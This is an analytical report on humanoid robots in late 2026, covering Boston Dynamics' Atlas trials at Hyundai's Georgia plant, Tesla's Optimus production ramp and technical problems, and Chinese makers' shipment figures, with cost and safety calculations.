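By early December 2026, Hyundai had completed one factory trial of Atlas and was training more of the robots on the site of its car plant in Georgia. Atlas still had no regular job on a production line, and Hyundai did not plan to give it one until 2028. Investors had driven up Hyundai's shares in January in anticipation of work that was then about two years away at best.

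| Stage | Planned date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial at the Metaplant | 2025 | Completed |
| Fleet for RMAC | 2026 | Robots in training, number not given |
| Fleet for Google DeepMind | 2026 | Number not given |
| Tests at a company outside the group | Early 2027 | Agreed with the chip maker GlobalFoundries |
| Parts sequencing at the Metaplant | 2028 | Practice at RMAC |
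| Capacity for 30,000 robots a year | 2028 | About four Atlases a month in early 2026 |
| Assembly of vehicle components | 2030 | Still a goal |

### Sorting roof racks

CBS's *60 Minutes* showed the trial on January 4, 2026, the night before Atlas walked on stage at CES. American Bazaar dates the test to October 2025. Atlas practiced sorting roof racks for the assembly line while workers looked on. This was the prototype with three-fingered grippers, since the product version was not yet public. The program's introduction, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*, places the robot in a back corner of the parts warehouse.

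The Metaplant builds several models, and consecutive cars on the line may need different roof racks, so someone has to take the racks out of storage and arrange them in the order of the cars. If one is out of place, a worker farther along has to stop and look for the right one. The racks are rigid, which makes them easier to grip than a cable or a rubber seal, but they are long enough to hit things when the robot turns.

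The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026) says that Atlas did the sorting without human help, and TTNews quotes the broadcast as saying, "He's working autonomously." Weindl, in *Atlas sorts car parts*, writes a little more cautiously that Atlas worked "largely without human assistance". The word "largely" could matter a great deal, because a worker would have to stay nearby all day if Atlas often needed help. None of these accounts says how many racks Atlas sorted, how long each took or how often a person stepped in.

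### Was Atlas already doing useful work?

Electrek reported in January that Atlas was already at work. But the Associated Press, in an article carried by WBUR, wrote that the robot would start at a Hyundai plant by 2028 and that Hyundai still planned to "test out" Atlas there.

The AP article omits the trial but is much closer to the truth. Boston Dynamics described the work for Hyundai as "a completed deployment last year", so Atlas had probably left the warehouse by the time Electrek wrote that it was working there. In The Asia Business Daily's *Boston Dynamics Begins Deploying Humanoids at Hyundai Motor Plant*, a Hyundai official calls the trial a proof of concept, which is a test of whether an idea works at all. eWeek's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Humanoid Robot Enters the Factory Floor* (2026) reports Hyundai's view that full-time deployment was still years away. Robert Playter, then chief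 executive of Boston Dynamics, told CBS much the same, and CBS News described Atlas as "not ready to join the workforce yet".

A factory benefits from a robot only if the robot saves more labor than it takes up. A single prototype that engineers have brought in to practice almost certainly does not, even though the parts and the warehouse were certainly real. Electrek's best defense is that Zack Jackowski, who ran the Atlas program, called the sorting "real work" on the broadcast.

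### Training at RMAC

RMAC, the training center next to the car plant, began pilot operations in June 2026 and full operation on September 22, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*. Atlas is learning to sort parts into assembly order there and to prepare materials for the logistics teams that supply the line.

Hyundai's photographs show several Atlases carrying car parts around the training center, but they don't show whether a person is controlling the robots, as is often the case at this stage. 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026) reports that trainers are teaching the robots by teleoperation. This is the normal way to collect demonstrations, but it can make a busy training center look much like a factory full of working robots.

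Boston Dynamics plans to move RMAC into a new building on the same site in 2027, with about ten times the space. The expansion suggests that the company expects training to take more than a few months. RMAC's opening in September leaves only about 15 months before the start of 2028, although Hyundai could begin as late as December 2028 and still keep its promise.

On November 17, 2026, Boston Dynamics announced the first tests of Atlas outside the car industry. The tests will begin at GlobalFoundries early in 2027, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026), although its headline says Hyundai's robot has been "deployed" to a semiconductor factory. One aim is to find out which tasks a humanoid could do in a chip factory, so GlobalFoundries has not yet settled on a job for Atlas.

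The same announcement gives good evidence of useful work by Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog. Since April, two Spots at GlobalFoundries' plant in Singapore have covered about 900 kilometers and carried out more than 90,000 inspections, with 99 percent of missions successful. That is roughly 200 inspections per robot per day for seven and a half months. GlobalFoundries has used Spot in Vermont for more than four years and now plans to more than double its inspections. Neither Hyundai nor Boston Dynamics appears to have published comparable numbers for Atlas. It will be much easier to judge whether 2028 is realistic once they can report thousands of correctly sorted racks and a success rate over several months.

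### Four robots a month

Hyundai also has to build the robots. In May 2026, Jones (2026) reported in *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*, an article for Semafor, that former employees said Boston Dynamics was making roughly four Atlases a month. The company did not give a different figure in its reply, but said "we are quickly scaling up our capacity." As of early December, neither company appears to have published a newer count.

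The reply also said that Boston Dynamics was "currently switching from the prototype to the production version of Atlas". In January, the company had announced that production of the new robots would begin immediately. Both statements can be true if it built a few early units while still changing the design, which its engineers said in March they were doing. But the reply suggests that many of the four robots a month were prototypes.

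Four robots a month is 48 a year. To reach 30,000 a year by the end of 2028, Boston Dynamics would have to multiply its output by 625, which means doubling it about every three and a half months from May 2026. Production would not rise that smoothly in practice. A new factory adds a lot of capacity at once, so much depends on when it opens.

In June, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a $100 million, 323,000-square-foot (30,000-square-meter) site in Waltham, Massachusetts, near its headquarters. The site will bring together operations from three existing buildings, including research, training and "advanced manufacturing", and the company expects it to create 1,250 jobs by 2033. It should help Boston Dynamics build more than four robots a month. The factory for 30,000 robots a year is a separate project that Hyundai was still "planning" in September, according to a company official. Hyundai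 broke ground on the Metaplant in October 2022 and built its first cars there two years later. On a similar schedule, a robot factory could open in late 2028 if construction began by the end of 2026, but it would need more time to reach full production.

권 (2026) reported in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* at the end of October that Hyundai was concentrating on improving Atlas's AI, cameras and batteries and on building a supply chain for them.

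### The plan for 25,000 Atlases

Boston Dynamics' targets grew faster than its output. In November 2025 Aya Durbin, its product manager for humanoids, said in a webinar that the goal was to deploy "thousands" within the next five to ten years. The Asia Business Daily called this conservative and realistic compared with rivals' targets. According to Pearl, Boston Dynamics told investors in May 2026 that it planned to manufacture 30,000 humanoids by 2028, 25,000 for Hyundai and Kia factories and 5,000 for other buyers.

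Other accounts of the plan are less dramatic. Lee reports that Hyundai wants to deploy the 25,000 "over the next few years" and that the new factory could build 30,000 robots a year. If so, the two figures cover different periods, and the difference between them is not the number left for outside customers. The Asia Business Daily adds that Hyundai's original figure of 30,000 a year included robot dogs and logistics robots as well as humanoids. Read cautiously, these accounts suggest that Hyundai wants 25,000 Atlases eventually and a factory large enough to supply them, but has not promised that they will all be at work in 2028.

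### A change of leadership

Several of the people who designed this plan have since left. Playter retired in February 2026, a month after the CES launch. The chief operating officer and the chief strategy officer followed, and Jones reports that other researchers and senior engineers left too. Aaron Saunders, the chief technology officer, had already gone to Google DeepMind.

Former employees told Semafor that the board pushed the executives out because it was unhappy that competitors were catching up, and that the company was under pressure to deliver working humanoids to Hyundai sooner. Boston Dynamics described the changes as preparation for its "next chapter", in which it would need a structure suited to mass production. Former employees may hold a grudge, and a company working toward a stock market listing has reason to make departures sound orderly. But both explanations describe a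 research company whose owner now wants large numbers of robots.

Playter had publicly warned against impatience, telling CBS News in January that there was "definitely a hype cycle" around humanoids and that "building reliable machines takes time". He also said Boston Dynamics was still technically in the lead but could fall behind China because of the scale of Chinese investment. If the board shared his concern about China, it may have found his call for patience hard to accept.

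Rohit Prasad took over as chief executive on October 7, more than seven months after Playter left. He worked on AI at Amazon, and Pearl points out that he has little robotics experience, though he helped put AI software into a physical product that millions of people bought. His background suits one of Atlas's two main problems, teaching it enough skills. It is less obviously suited to the other, building Atlas in large numbers, for which he will have to rely on Hyundai. Jackowski stayed and became chief product and technology officer, which gave the Atlas program some continuity.

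### Can Atlas become cheap?

Boston Dynamics has not published what Atlas costs to build. Pearl cites expert estimates from the Korea Herald that one robot costs $130,000 to $140,000 now and would cost about $30,000 once the company had made 50,000. That fall of more than three quarters is less extreme than it sounds because it is spread over such a large increase in production.

In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a similar percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. Workers get faster, engineers remove unnecessary parts, and suppliers lower their prices for larger orders. This pattern is called a learning curve:

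cost = starting cost × (1 − r)ᵈ

Here r is the fall in cost per doubling and d is the number of doublings. The estimates do not say how many Atlases the company had built at the starting cost. Suppose it was 50, about a year's output at four a month. Going from 50 to 50,000 is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With a starting cost of $135,000, the middle of the range, the calculation is

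(30,000 ÷ 135,000)^(1/10) ≈ 0.86

Each doubling would therefore have to cut the cost by about 14 percent.

| Total Atlases built | Doublings from 50 | Cost of the next robot |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | $135,000 |
| 100 | 1 | $116,000 |
| 400 | 3 | $86,000 |
| 1,600 | 5 | $64,000 |
| 6,400 | 7 | $47,000 |
| 25,600 | 9 | $35,000 |
| 51,200 | 10 | $30,000 |

The answer depends on the assumed starting count of 50. If the company had built only 10 robots at the starting cost, the cost would need to fall by 11 to 12 percent per doubling, compared with about 20 percent if it had built 500. Solar panels have become roughly 20 percent cheaper per doubling over several decades, so 14 percent is ambitious but believable.

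About two thirds of the fall in cost would come by the 1,600th robot, and the company would have to build almost 50,000 more to get the rest. Hyundai would therefore not have to run its factory at full capacity before Atlas became much cheaper to build. If the curve holds, the first 25,000 robots would cost about $1.1 billion, or an average of $44,000 each, compared with about $3.4 billion at today's cost.

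The main weakness of the calculation is that it treats the whole robot as new. Atlas also contains computer chips, cameras and battery cells that other industries already buy by the million, and building more Atlases will hardly affect their price. If those parts stay at $15,000 per robot, the cost of everything else has to fall from $120,000 to $15,000, which requires a drop of about 19 percent per doubling instead of 14. Design changes would also slow the learning, since workers and suppliers would have to start again on each new part. Using only two types of actuator throughout the body should help, because suppliers get many times more practice with each one.

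Cost may not be the biggest obstacle. If a $135,000 robot worked 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, for the three years that Boston Dynamics gives as its minimum life, it would cost about $11 per hour of work. A $30,000 robot would cost $2.50. These figures leave out electricity, repairs, software and the people who train and supervise the robot, but even the higher one is well below what an American car worker costs. The comparison assumes that the robot is as fast as the worker. At half the speed, the $135,000 robot would cost about $22 for the same amount of work, and at a quarter of the speed about $45. Hyundai could therefore gain more in the next two years from a faster and more reliable Atlas than from a cheaper one.

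### The union dispute

Hyundai's unions are worried about a robot that can compete with a worker's wages. Hyundai plans to use 25,000 Atlases in Hyundai and Kia factories around the world, likely including those in South Korea, where the unions are strong. In June 2026 The Korea Times reported that Hyundai Motor's union was set to use a strike as leverage against deploying Atlas. In July, Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker Its Own Workers Went On* (2026) described Boston Dynamics as a company that Hyundai's workers had gone on strike to stop. Korean car workers usually bargain over pay and conditions at the same time, so the robots may not have been the only reason for the strike.

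凤凰网 reports that Kia's union has demanded a dedicated body to protect workers' rights in the age of AI. Such a body could give workers a say before the robots arrive, while they can still negotiate retraining, transfers and which jobs the robots will take first.

Hyundai's vice chair, Jang Jae-hoon, answered that the robot fleets will still need people to operate, train and maintain them. Playter made the same argument in January. It is true, but it leaves open how many workers Hyundai will need, where, and whether today's employees will qualify.

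As a rough example, suppose 25,000 Atlases each work two shifts a day as fast as a person, doing the work of 50,000 people. If one person can look after ten robots at a time, the fleet creates 5,000 jobs, a tenth of the number it could replace. At half a person's speed, the robots do the work of 25,000 people and still create only 5,000 jobs. A technician might look after fewer than ten robots at first, but Hyundai has a strong incentive to raise that number, because a robot that needs constant attention saves little money.

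Hyundai could avoid layoffs by building more cars. Lim Eunyoung, an analyst at Samsung Securities, told The Asia Business Daily that full automation with humanoids could raise a plant's output by more than 60 percent. But Hyundai would have to find buyers for the extra cars, and a fully automated plant would still need few production workers. The new jobs are also unlikely to help assembly workers in South Korea who are worried about layoffs, because RMAC is in Georgia and the 1,250 jobs planned for the Waltham site are in Massachusetts.

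Atlas has not replaced anyone yet, so the unions are bargaining over a future threat. Their position may be strongest now, because Hyundai needs its Korean factories to keep running while it pays for the robots. A strike would be much less effective once the robots could do part of the strikers' work.

### Safety rules for robots that can fall over

Workers near Atlas also worry that it might hurt them. During the 60 Minutes visit, the robot fell while attempting a duck walk. Scott Kuindersma, the company's vice president of robotics research, was pleased, because engineers often learn something new about the system from a fall. That attitude is reasonable in a laboratory, but a factory has to plan for falls before they happen.

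If a 90-kilogram robot topples and its center of mass drops by 85 centimeters, it releases

energy = mass × gravity × drop = 90 × 9.8 × 0.85 ≈ 750 joules

A 15-kilogram box would release about the same after falling five meters. Any load in the robot's hands would add to it.

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was developed around arms bolted in place. Cutting the power makes such an arm safe but would make Atlas collapse, so the equipment that lowers the robot's body must be reliable enough to protect people when something else fails. The International Organization for Standardization therefore began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. It was still in draft in 2025.

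The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognized hazards that could kill or seriously injure them, and they must make machinery safe before anyone services it. For a humanoid, that would mean securing the robot so it could not fall or move while a technician replaced a leg. Hyundai can legally test Atlas under these rules, but it must decide for itself what counts as safe and be able to defend that decision after an accident.

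One established method is to calculate how far away a robot must start to react to an approaching person:

distance = walking speed × stopping time + distance the robot moves while stopping

Safety engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 meters per second. If Atlas needs one second to notice someone and stop, and moves 0.4 meters in that time, it has to react when the person is 2 meters away. Boston Dynamics also currently has the robot slow down or pause at that distance. If the robot could stop in half a second and within 0.2 meters, 1 meter would be enough.

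But this formula assumes that a robot is no longer dangerous once it has stopped. A 1.9-meter robot that falls like a plank can hit someone almost 2 meters away, or farther if its arms are stretched out. To shrink the distance safely, Boston Dynamics will need to show that Atlas stops quickly and very rarely falls.

InsideEVs mentions padding on the product version as a further precaution. Boston Dynamics designed the robot to work without a fence, but a factory manager would want an independent assessment before taking one down. Until then, Hyundai can keep people out of the area where Atlas works. That would be fairly easy for parts sequencing in a corner of a warehouse, but much harder for the assembly work planned for 2030, where people and robots may have to reach into the same car.

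## How close is Tesla to a useful Optimus?

Tesla can build humanoids much faster than Boston Dynamics, but it has little useful work for them. By August 2026, Tesla was making several hundred Optimus robots a week, while Boston Dynamics had been making about four Atlases a month in the spring. Musk does not expect to have a robot ready for other companies until about the end of 2027.

### A car line becomes a robot line

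Tesla began 2026 far behind its own plans. In January 2025, Musk forecast about 10,000 Optimus robots for that year, a goal Tesla missed completely, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that early production would be "agonizingly slow".

The third generation of Optimus is the first that Tesla designed for mass production, and the company had planned to present it by the end of March. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Confirms Optimus 3 Delay* (2026) quotes Musk as saying on March 31 that the robot was walking around but needed "some finishing touches". In April he moved the presentation to about the middle of the year. According to Electrek, Tesla's explanation was that competitors study its videos frame by frame and copy what they can. That may be true, but it also gives Tesla a convenient reason to show very little.

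Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May and converted their line in Fremont, California. It moved the line's workers and engineers to the robot program, along with dozens of people from the Model Y. TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026) gives late July or August as the planned start of production. Musk said that replacing a whole line in four months would be "an insanely fast speed", according to eWeek's article of the same title.

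*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes a report from the technology news site The Information, which has the best figures for what followed. Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in small test batches during the second quarter, and several hundred a week in August.

Tesla then announced in its third-quarter report, on October 21, that production had started. 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, quotes the company as saying that Optimus was now in production on the high-volume line in Fremont, and that the robots from this line were the first of production quality. PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026) had already described the robot as in production in July, but the October statement was specifically about the new line.

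The conversion therefore went roughly to plan, which is unusual for Optimus. However, a car maker should be good at this kind of job.

### Hundreds a week, not 20,000

Tesla designed the Fremont line to build a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. On the October earnings call, Musk said only that Tesla had installed most of the equipment. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) quotes his estimate that reaching the full rate would take "a year, maybe longer". Some headlines make the full rate sound like the present one, including TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*, which goes on to say that Optimus production "ramps up to hit 20,000 robots a week".

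If "several hundred" means 400, Tesla was building robots at 2 percent of the planned rate in August:

| | Robots a week | Share of the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | A few dozen (say 40) | 0.2% |
| August 2026 | Several hundred (say 400) | 2% |
| Managers' goal for the end of 2026 | More than 1,000 | More than 5% |
| Full rate | 20,000 | 100% |

Even 700 robots a week would be only 3.5 percent of the full rate of 20,000. Tesla would have to double its output about every two and a half months to get from 400 a week to the full rate by October 2027, the earliest date that fits Musk's estimate. The pay award that shareholders approved for Musk in 2025 includes a goal of one million robots, which would take about 48 years to build at 400 a week and one year at the full rate.

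Tesla has not confirmed The Information's figures. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) points out that the October report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue and left its production capacity blank. Companies with impressive numbers usually publish them.

As Musk warned in January, the need for entirely new parts slows production. By his count, Optimus has about 10,000 of them. Suppose that on a given day each part has a 99.99 percent chance of being in stock and fitting properly. The chance that all of them do is

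0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Tesla can reduce the problem by stocking spare parts, but that works badly while engineers are still changing the design, because a change can make the parts useless. According to The Information, parts were misaligned on the assembly line and suppliers struggled to maintain quality at larger volumes.

A second Optimus factory, in Texas, is due to start production around the summer of 2027, and Tesla wants it eventually to build 10 million robots a year. That is about five times the number of cars Tesla would deliver in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate of 486,500 a quarter.

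### Where the robots go

Most of the robots stay inside Tesla for testing, training and collecting data. Some work in its factories, but The Information reports that Tesla keeps them in tightly controlled, supervised areas and programs them for specific tasks.

Ordinary robot arms can do such fixed jobs faster, and a robot that needs a person watching it may save no labor. Tesla has not published a list of the robots' tasks, their success rates or their hours of work, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the robots is worth its running costs.

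Tesla also plans to sell a different version from the robots now leaving the line, and that version still has to pass stricter durability and reliability tests. Tesla said in its October report that its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product, which can be true even though the product itself is unfinished.

### Soft fingers that have to last

Musk named three problems on the October call: the hands, wear across the whole robot, and its AI. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that an Optimus engineer called the hand one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said Tesla still had concerns about the reliability of its custom gears.

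The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects. A soft fingertip flattens slightly against a cup, which spreads the pressure and improves the grip. But soft materials generally wear away faster than hard ones, and as Musk pointed out, a robot's skin cannot heal. A hand that closes once every ten seconds for 16 hours a day would close more than 170,000 times in a month.

Touch sensors make the conflict worse. 雷科技's *Optimus量产在即！远不如中国机器人强大，马斯克是最大优势？* (2026) reports Musk as saying that the sensors break easily because they sit so close to the surface of the finger. Burying them deeper would protect them, but the material above would spread out the pressure, so the robot would locate contact less precisely. The sensors also have to distinguish the bending of the finger from the force of an object.

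Tesla's hand closes its fingers by pulling on cables called tendons, much as muscles in the human forearm do. This keeps heavy motors out of the fingers, but the cables can stretch or fray, which makes the grip less accurate. 雷科技 writes that Tesla has not yet found a way to make the finger joints and touch sensors durable and the skin replaceable at the same time. Boston Dynamics chose a simpler hand for Atlas partly to avoid such problems.

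### A robot that wears out in a month

Musk also said Tesla had to make sure Optimus does not wear out after a month of use, though he did not say that the current robots last only that long.

A robot's lifetime has an enormous effect on what its work costs. Suppose that a $30,000 Optimus, the top of Tesla's promised price range, works 16 hours a day, 250 days a year:

| Lifetime | Hours of work | Cost of the robot per hour |
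|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 333 | $90 |
| 6 months | 2,000 | $15 |
| 1 year | 4,000 | $7.50 |
| 3 years | 12,000 | $2.50 |

At $90 an hour, a factory would do better to hire people. A technician would replace a worn hand or gear instead of the whole robot, so the actual cost would be lower. But frequent repairs require spare parts and skilled workers, and the robot can't work while it is being repaired.

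Durability is also slow to test. Engineers can run a joint around the clock under heavy loads to learn whether it would survive three years of normal use, but they may miss damage that builds up slowly, such as rubber hardening with age. Tesla has to repeat at least some of the testing every time it changes the hand or the gears.

### Learning by practicing

The third problem is that Optimus generalizes poorly. Tesla wants a robot that can take on an open-ended task in a place it has not seen, but the ones in its factories do jobs that engineers have set up for them. Musk said Tesla was still working through problems with the AI's architecture, the basic design of its neural network, so more data alone may not be enough.

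Tesla nevertheless argued in July that Optimus would be the first humanoid to learn work without programming. PYMNTS explains that the robot learns from what it sees instead of from code. This is reasonable as a goal, but "first" is hard to defend because Atlas and Apollo 2 already learn tasks from human demonstrations.

Tesla's cars collect driving data from millions of customers, but it has no comparable fleet of humanoids, so it has the same shortage of robot data as everyone else. To address this, it plans an Optimus Academy where 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practice tasks. In *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Musk compared the robots to small children, who start out wobbly and learn by playing.

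The robots would first learn from human examples. Tesla records its factory workers, employs a team to demonstrate tasks and uses videos from the internet. Business Insider, cited by Stanciuc, reported that trainers in Fremont wear helmets with cameras. The robots need these examples first because a robot that moves at random will almost never pick up a bracket, so it has almost no successes to learn from.

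The robots then practice by themselves, in simulation and in the real world, and the network learns from what worked. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the program, calls this self-play, a term from games such as Go, where software improves by playing against copies of itself. Go has clear rules, so a computer can always determine who won. For a robot folding a shirt, someone has to define a good fold, and software has to recognize one from camera images. Someone also has to crumple the shirt again before the next attempt, although a second robot could perhaps do that.

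If 10,000 robots practiced at the Academy for 16 hours a day, they would record 160,000 hours of data daily, but Tesla would have to keep finding new tasks and objects to make the recordings useful.

The plan also depends on the other two problems. At 400 robots a week, Tesla would need 25 weeks to build 10,000 robots and 50 weeks to build 20,000. But the number of robots working at any time cannot exceed

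robots built per week × average lifetime in weeks

If each robot lasted only a month, 400 new ones a week would keep at most about 1,700 in use, and a fleet of 10,000 would require 2,300 new ones a week. If each lasted a year, 400 a week would be enough for a fleet of about 20,000. Hands matter too, because a robot with a broken finger cannot practice gripping. If Tesla later changes the hand, some of what the robots learned with the old one will no longer apply.

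Building 20,000 robots at $30,000 each would cost $600 million, and the early ones may well cost more. Tesla's operating profit for the third quarter was $718 million, down 56 percent from a year earlier, and its research and development spending rose 69 percent to about $2.8 billion. Tesla can afford the Academy, but it would have to pay for thousands of robots before selling any to outside customers.

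### A faster chip

Tesla plans to put its new AI5 chip into Optimus around April 2027. 胡 reports that AI5 has roughly ten times the computing power of the current AI4. The robot could then run a larger neural network, or run the same one more often and react sooner when a part slips.

In early October Musk halved the memory planned for AI5 to 72 gigabytes because of cost and the needs of mass production, according to 雷科技. He said this would not reduce the performance of Optimus, and it probably won't in the near term. At two bytes per parameter, 72 gigabytes can hold a network of 36 billion parameters, 80 times as many as the model Boston Dynamics uses on Atlas. The practical limit is lower because the network also needs memory for images and calculations.

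The schedule has little slack. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports that Tesla expects its AI5 chip to enter production in the second quarter of 2027. If production starts in June, Optimus cannot have the chip in quantity before the summer. AI5 also won't improve the hands or gears, and a faster computer cannot make up for a neural network that has had too little training.

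### Dates that keep moving

Musk has postponed deliveries to other companies several times. Morris (2024) reports the first two dates in this table:

| Date of Musk's statement | When other companies would get Optimus |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | 2025 |
| July 2024 | 2026, "hopefully" in large numbers |
| April 2026 | "Sometime next year" |
| October 2026 | Around the end of 2027 |

In April 2024, the first outside delivery was expected within 20 months. Two and a half years later, it was still expected to be about 14 months away. The latest date is more believable than the earlier ones in one respect, because Tesla now has a working production line. But durability and AI are still research problems, and Musk expects to solve both by the date he wants deliveries to start, which leaves almost no time for customer trials.

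The first customers would use Optimus for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. 易 reports that Musk warned against expecting large sales in 2027.

In early December Musk again named the fourth quarter of 2027, which EconoTimes describes as when Tesla could reach large-scale production. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, describes it as the date for a useful Optimus at scale. That is a much stronger promise, because a factory can make thousands of robots a week that are good only for practice. Hale notes that Musk gave no number of robots and repeated the date from October, so he had not postponed it again.

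The statement fits his warning about sales if most robots built in late 2027 go to the Academy and Tesla's own factories. Tesla could then report high production figures while outsiders still had no way to judge the robots' work.

### The missing video

On the October call, Musk promised that within a month or two Tesla would publish a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. He argued, correctly, that many humanoid demonstrations look impressive but run scripted routines that would fail in the real world. Tesla has particular reason to address doubts about its demonstrations. At an event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus handing out water raised both hands toward its head and fell backward (Fortune, 2025). The gesture would fit a remote operator taking off a headset.

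As of early December 2026, Tesla does not appear to have released the video. Its original two-month deadline is December 21, but 中新经纬's *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展！* (2026) reported on November 19 that Musk was now promising a realistic demonstration of everyday interaction within the next two months, which would give Tesla until January.

Tesla released a video before its shareholder meeting in November that showed the Optimus production line for the first time, with a robot's head slowly emerging, according to 新浪网's *特斯拉股东大会预热视频首现Optimus机器人生产线* (2026). The video supports Tesla's claim that it is building robots, but doesn't show what they can do.

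A convincing video would be a single uncut take, labeled as not remotely controlled, in which a visitor chose the objects and moved them during the task. Tesla would also have to say how many attempts it filmed. A robot that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and Tesla could publish only the success.

### Is anyone close to Tesla?

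Musk claims that nobody is close to Tesla in humanoids. He can cite a production line designed for a million robots a year, Tesla's own chips and its experience with AI for cars. No other Western maker discussed here is known to build several hundred humanoids a week. At 400 a week, Tesla would take 13 weeks to build as many as AgiBot, the largest maker in Omdia's count, shipped in 2025.

Lambert replies that Boston Dynamics and XPeng, the Chinese car maker behind the humanoid Iron, look at least as far along as Tesla and face the same three problems. XPeng also makes cars in large numbers and develops its own driving software, which weakens the argument that Tesla's car business gives it an advantage. 雷科技 likewise writes that no company has fully solved hands, AI or the supply chain.

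Lambert's reply is persuasive about usefulness but not about manufacturing. Boston Dynamics has shown Atlas sorting real car parts autonomously, at least in a short trial, and Tesla has published nothing as good on Optimus. But at its spring production rate, Boston Dynamics would have needed more than 30 years to build as many robots as Tesla could make in a month. Electrek gave Atlas too much credit again in the spring, when it wrote that Boston Dynamics was shipping the robot to Hyundai's factories.

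易 doubts that building more robots has so far made any company's robots much better at their work. Tesla is betting that its Academy will change that. If Tesla is right, its production lead over Boston Dynamics could become a lead in skill, since it would have thousands of robots practicing while Boston Dynamics had perhaps a few hundred. If the hands keep breaking or the AI needs a new design, Tesla will have built thousands of robots that it has to modify or scrap.

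Tesla aims to start delivering Optimus to outside customers slightly before Hyundai plans to put Atlas to regular work in 2028. Hyundai hasn't changed its date since announcing it in January 2026, while Musk has pushed his back by at least two years since April 2024.

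## Why do Chinese companies sell the most humanoids, and does that put them ahead?

Chinese companies made almost all the humanoids that customers received in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, about as many as in all of 2025, and over 38,000 in the first nine months. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) reports that the five largest makers, all Chinese, shipped 85 percent of the third-quarter total. In August Counterpoint forecast more than 50,000 shipments for the full year, and reaching that would now take only about 12,000 in the fourth quarter.

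AgiBot is still first, but its share fell from 43 percent in the first half of the year to 28.8 percent in the third quarter, while UBTech jumped to third place, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Converting the shares into approximate numbers of robots shows what happened:

| Maker | Share, first half | Share, third quarter | Robots per quarter, first half | Robots, third quarter |
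|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 43% | 28.8% | 4,850 | 4,600 |
| Unitree | 31% | 26.1% | 3,500 | 4,200 |
| UBTech | 4.4% | 19.8% | 480 | 3,200 |
| Booster | Below 2.9% | 5.3% | Below 325 | 850 |
| Galbot | 5% | 5.0% | 550 | 800 |

AgiBot shipped almost as many robots as before but lost market share because the overall market grew. The company's own milestones are consistent with steady output. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) dates the 15,000th robot to June 28, less than three months after the 10,000th. AgiBot delivered its 20,000th on September 24, so the next 5,000 also took about three months.

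UBTech's rise is harder to explain. It reported selling 921 full-size humanoids in the first half, close to Counterpoint's figure, and then apparently shipped more than three times as many in half the time. During 2026 it raised its sales target for the Walker S factory robot to 5,000 and launched the U1, a reception robot. The extra robots could be either model.

Other firms' totals for the first half differ as much as they did for 2025. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's total as nearly 25,000.

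Koetsier's 95 percent seems to conflict with TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), which also cites IDC. Most likely, Chinese companies made 95 percent of the robots and customers in China received 77.9 percent. If so, Chinese makers sold a little under a fifth of their robots abroad.

Shipment counts also leave out most of Tesla's robots, because Tesla keeps them. Tesla was building roughly 400 a week in August. At that rate, it would build about 5,200 in a quarter, slightly more than AgiBot shipped. Chinese companies are far ahead in sales, but Tesla may already be close to the largest of them in production.

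### Who buys the robots

Counterpoint Research (2026) breaks down the 22,000 robots of the first half by use:

| Use | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performances, data collection and research | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Unitree sells its G1 mainly to universities, schools and entertainment companies, usually a few at a time. AgiBot's half-size X2 is popular with Chinese firms that rent robots out for shows. Leju, which came fifth in the first half, has supplied several centers where people teleoperate humanoids to produce training data.

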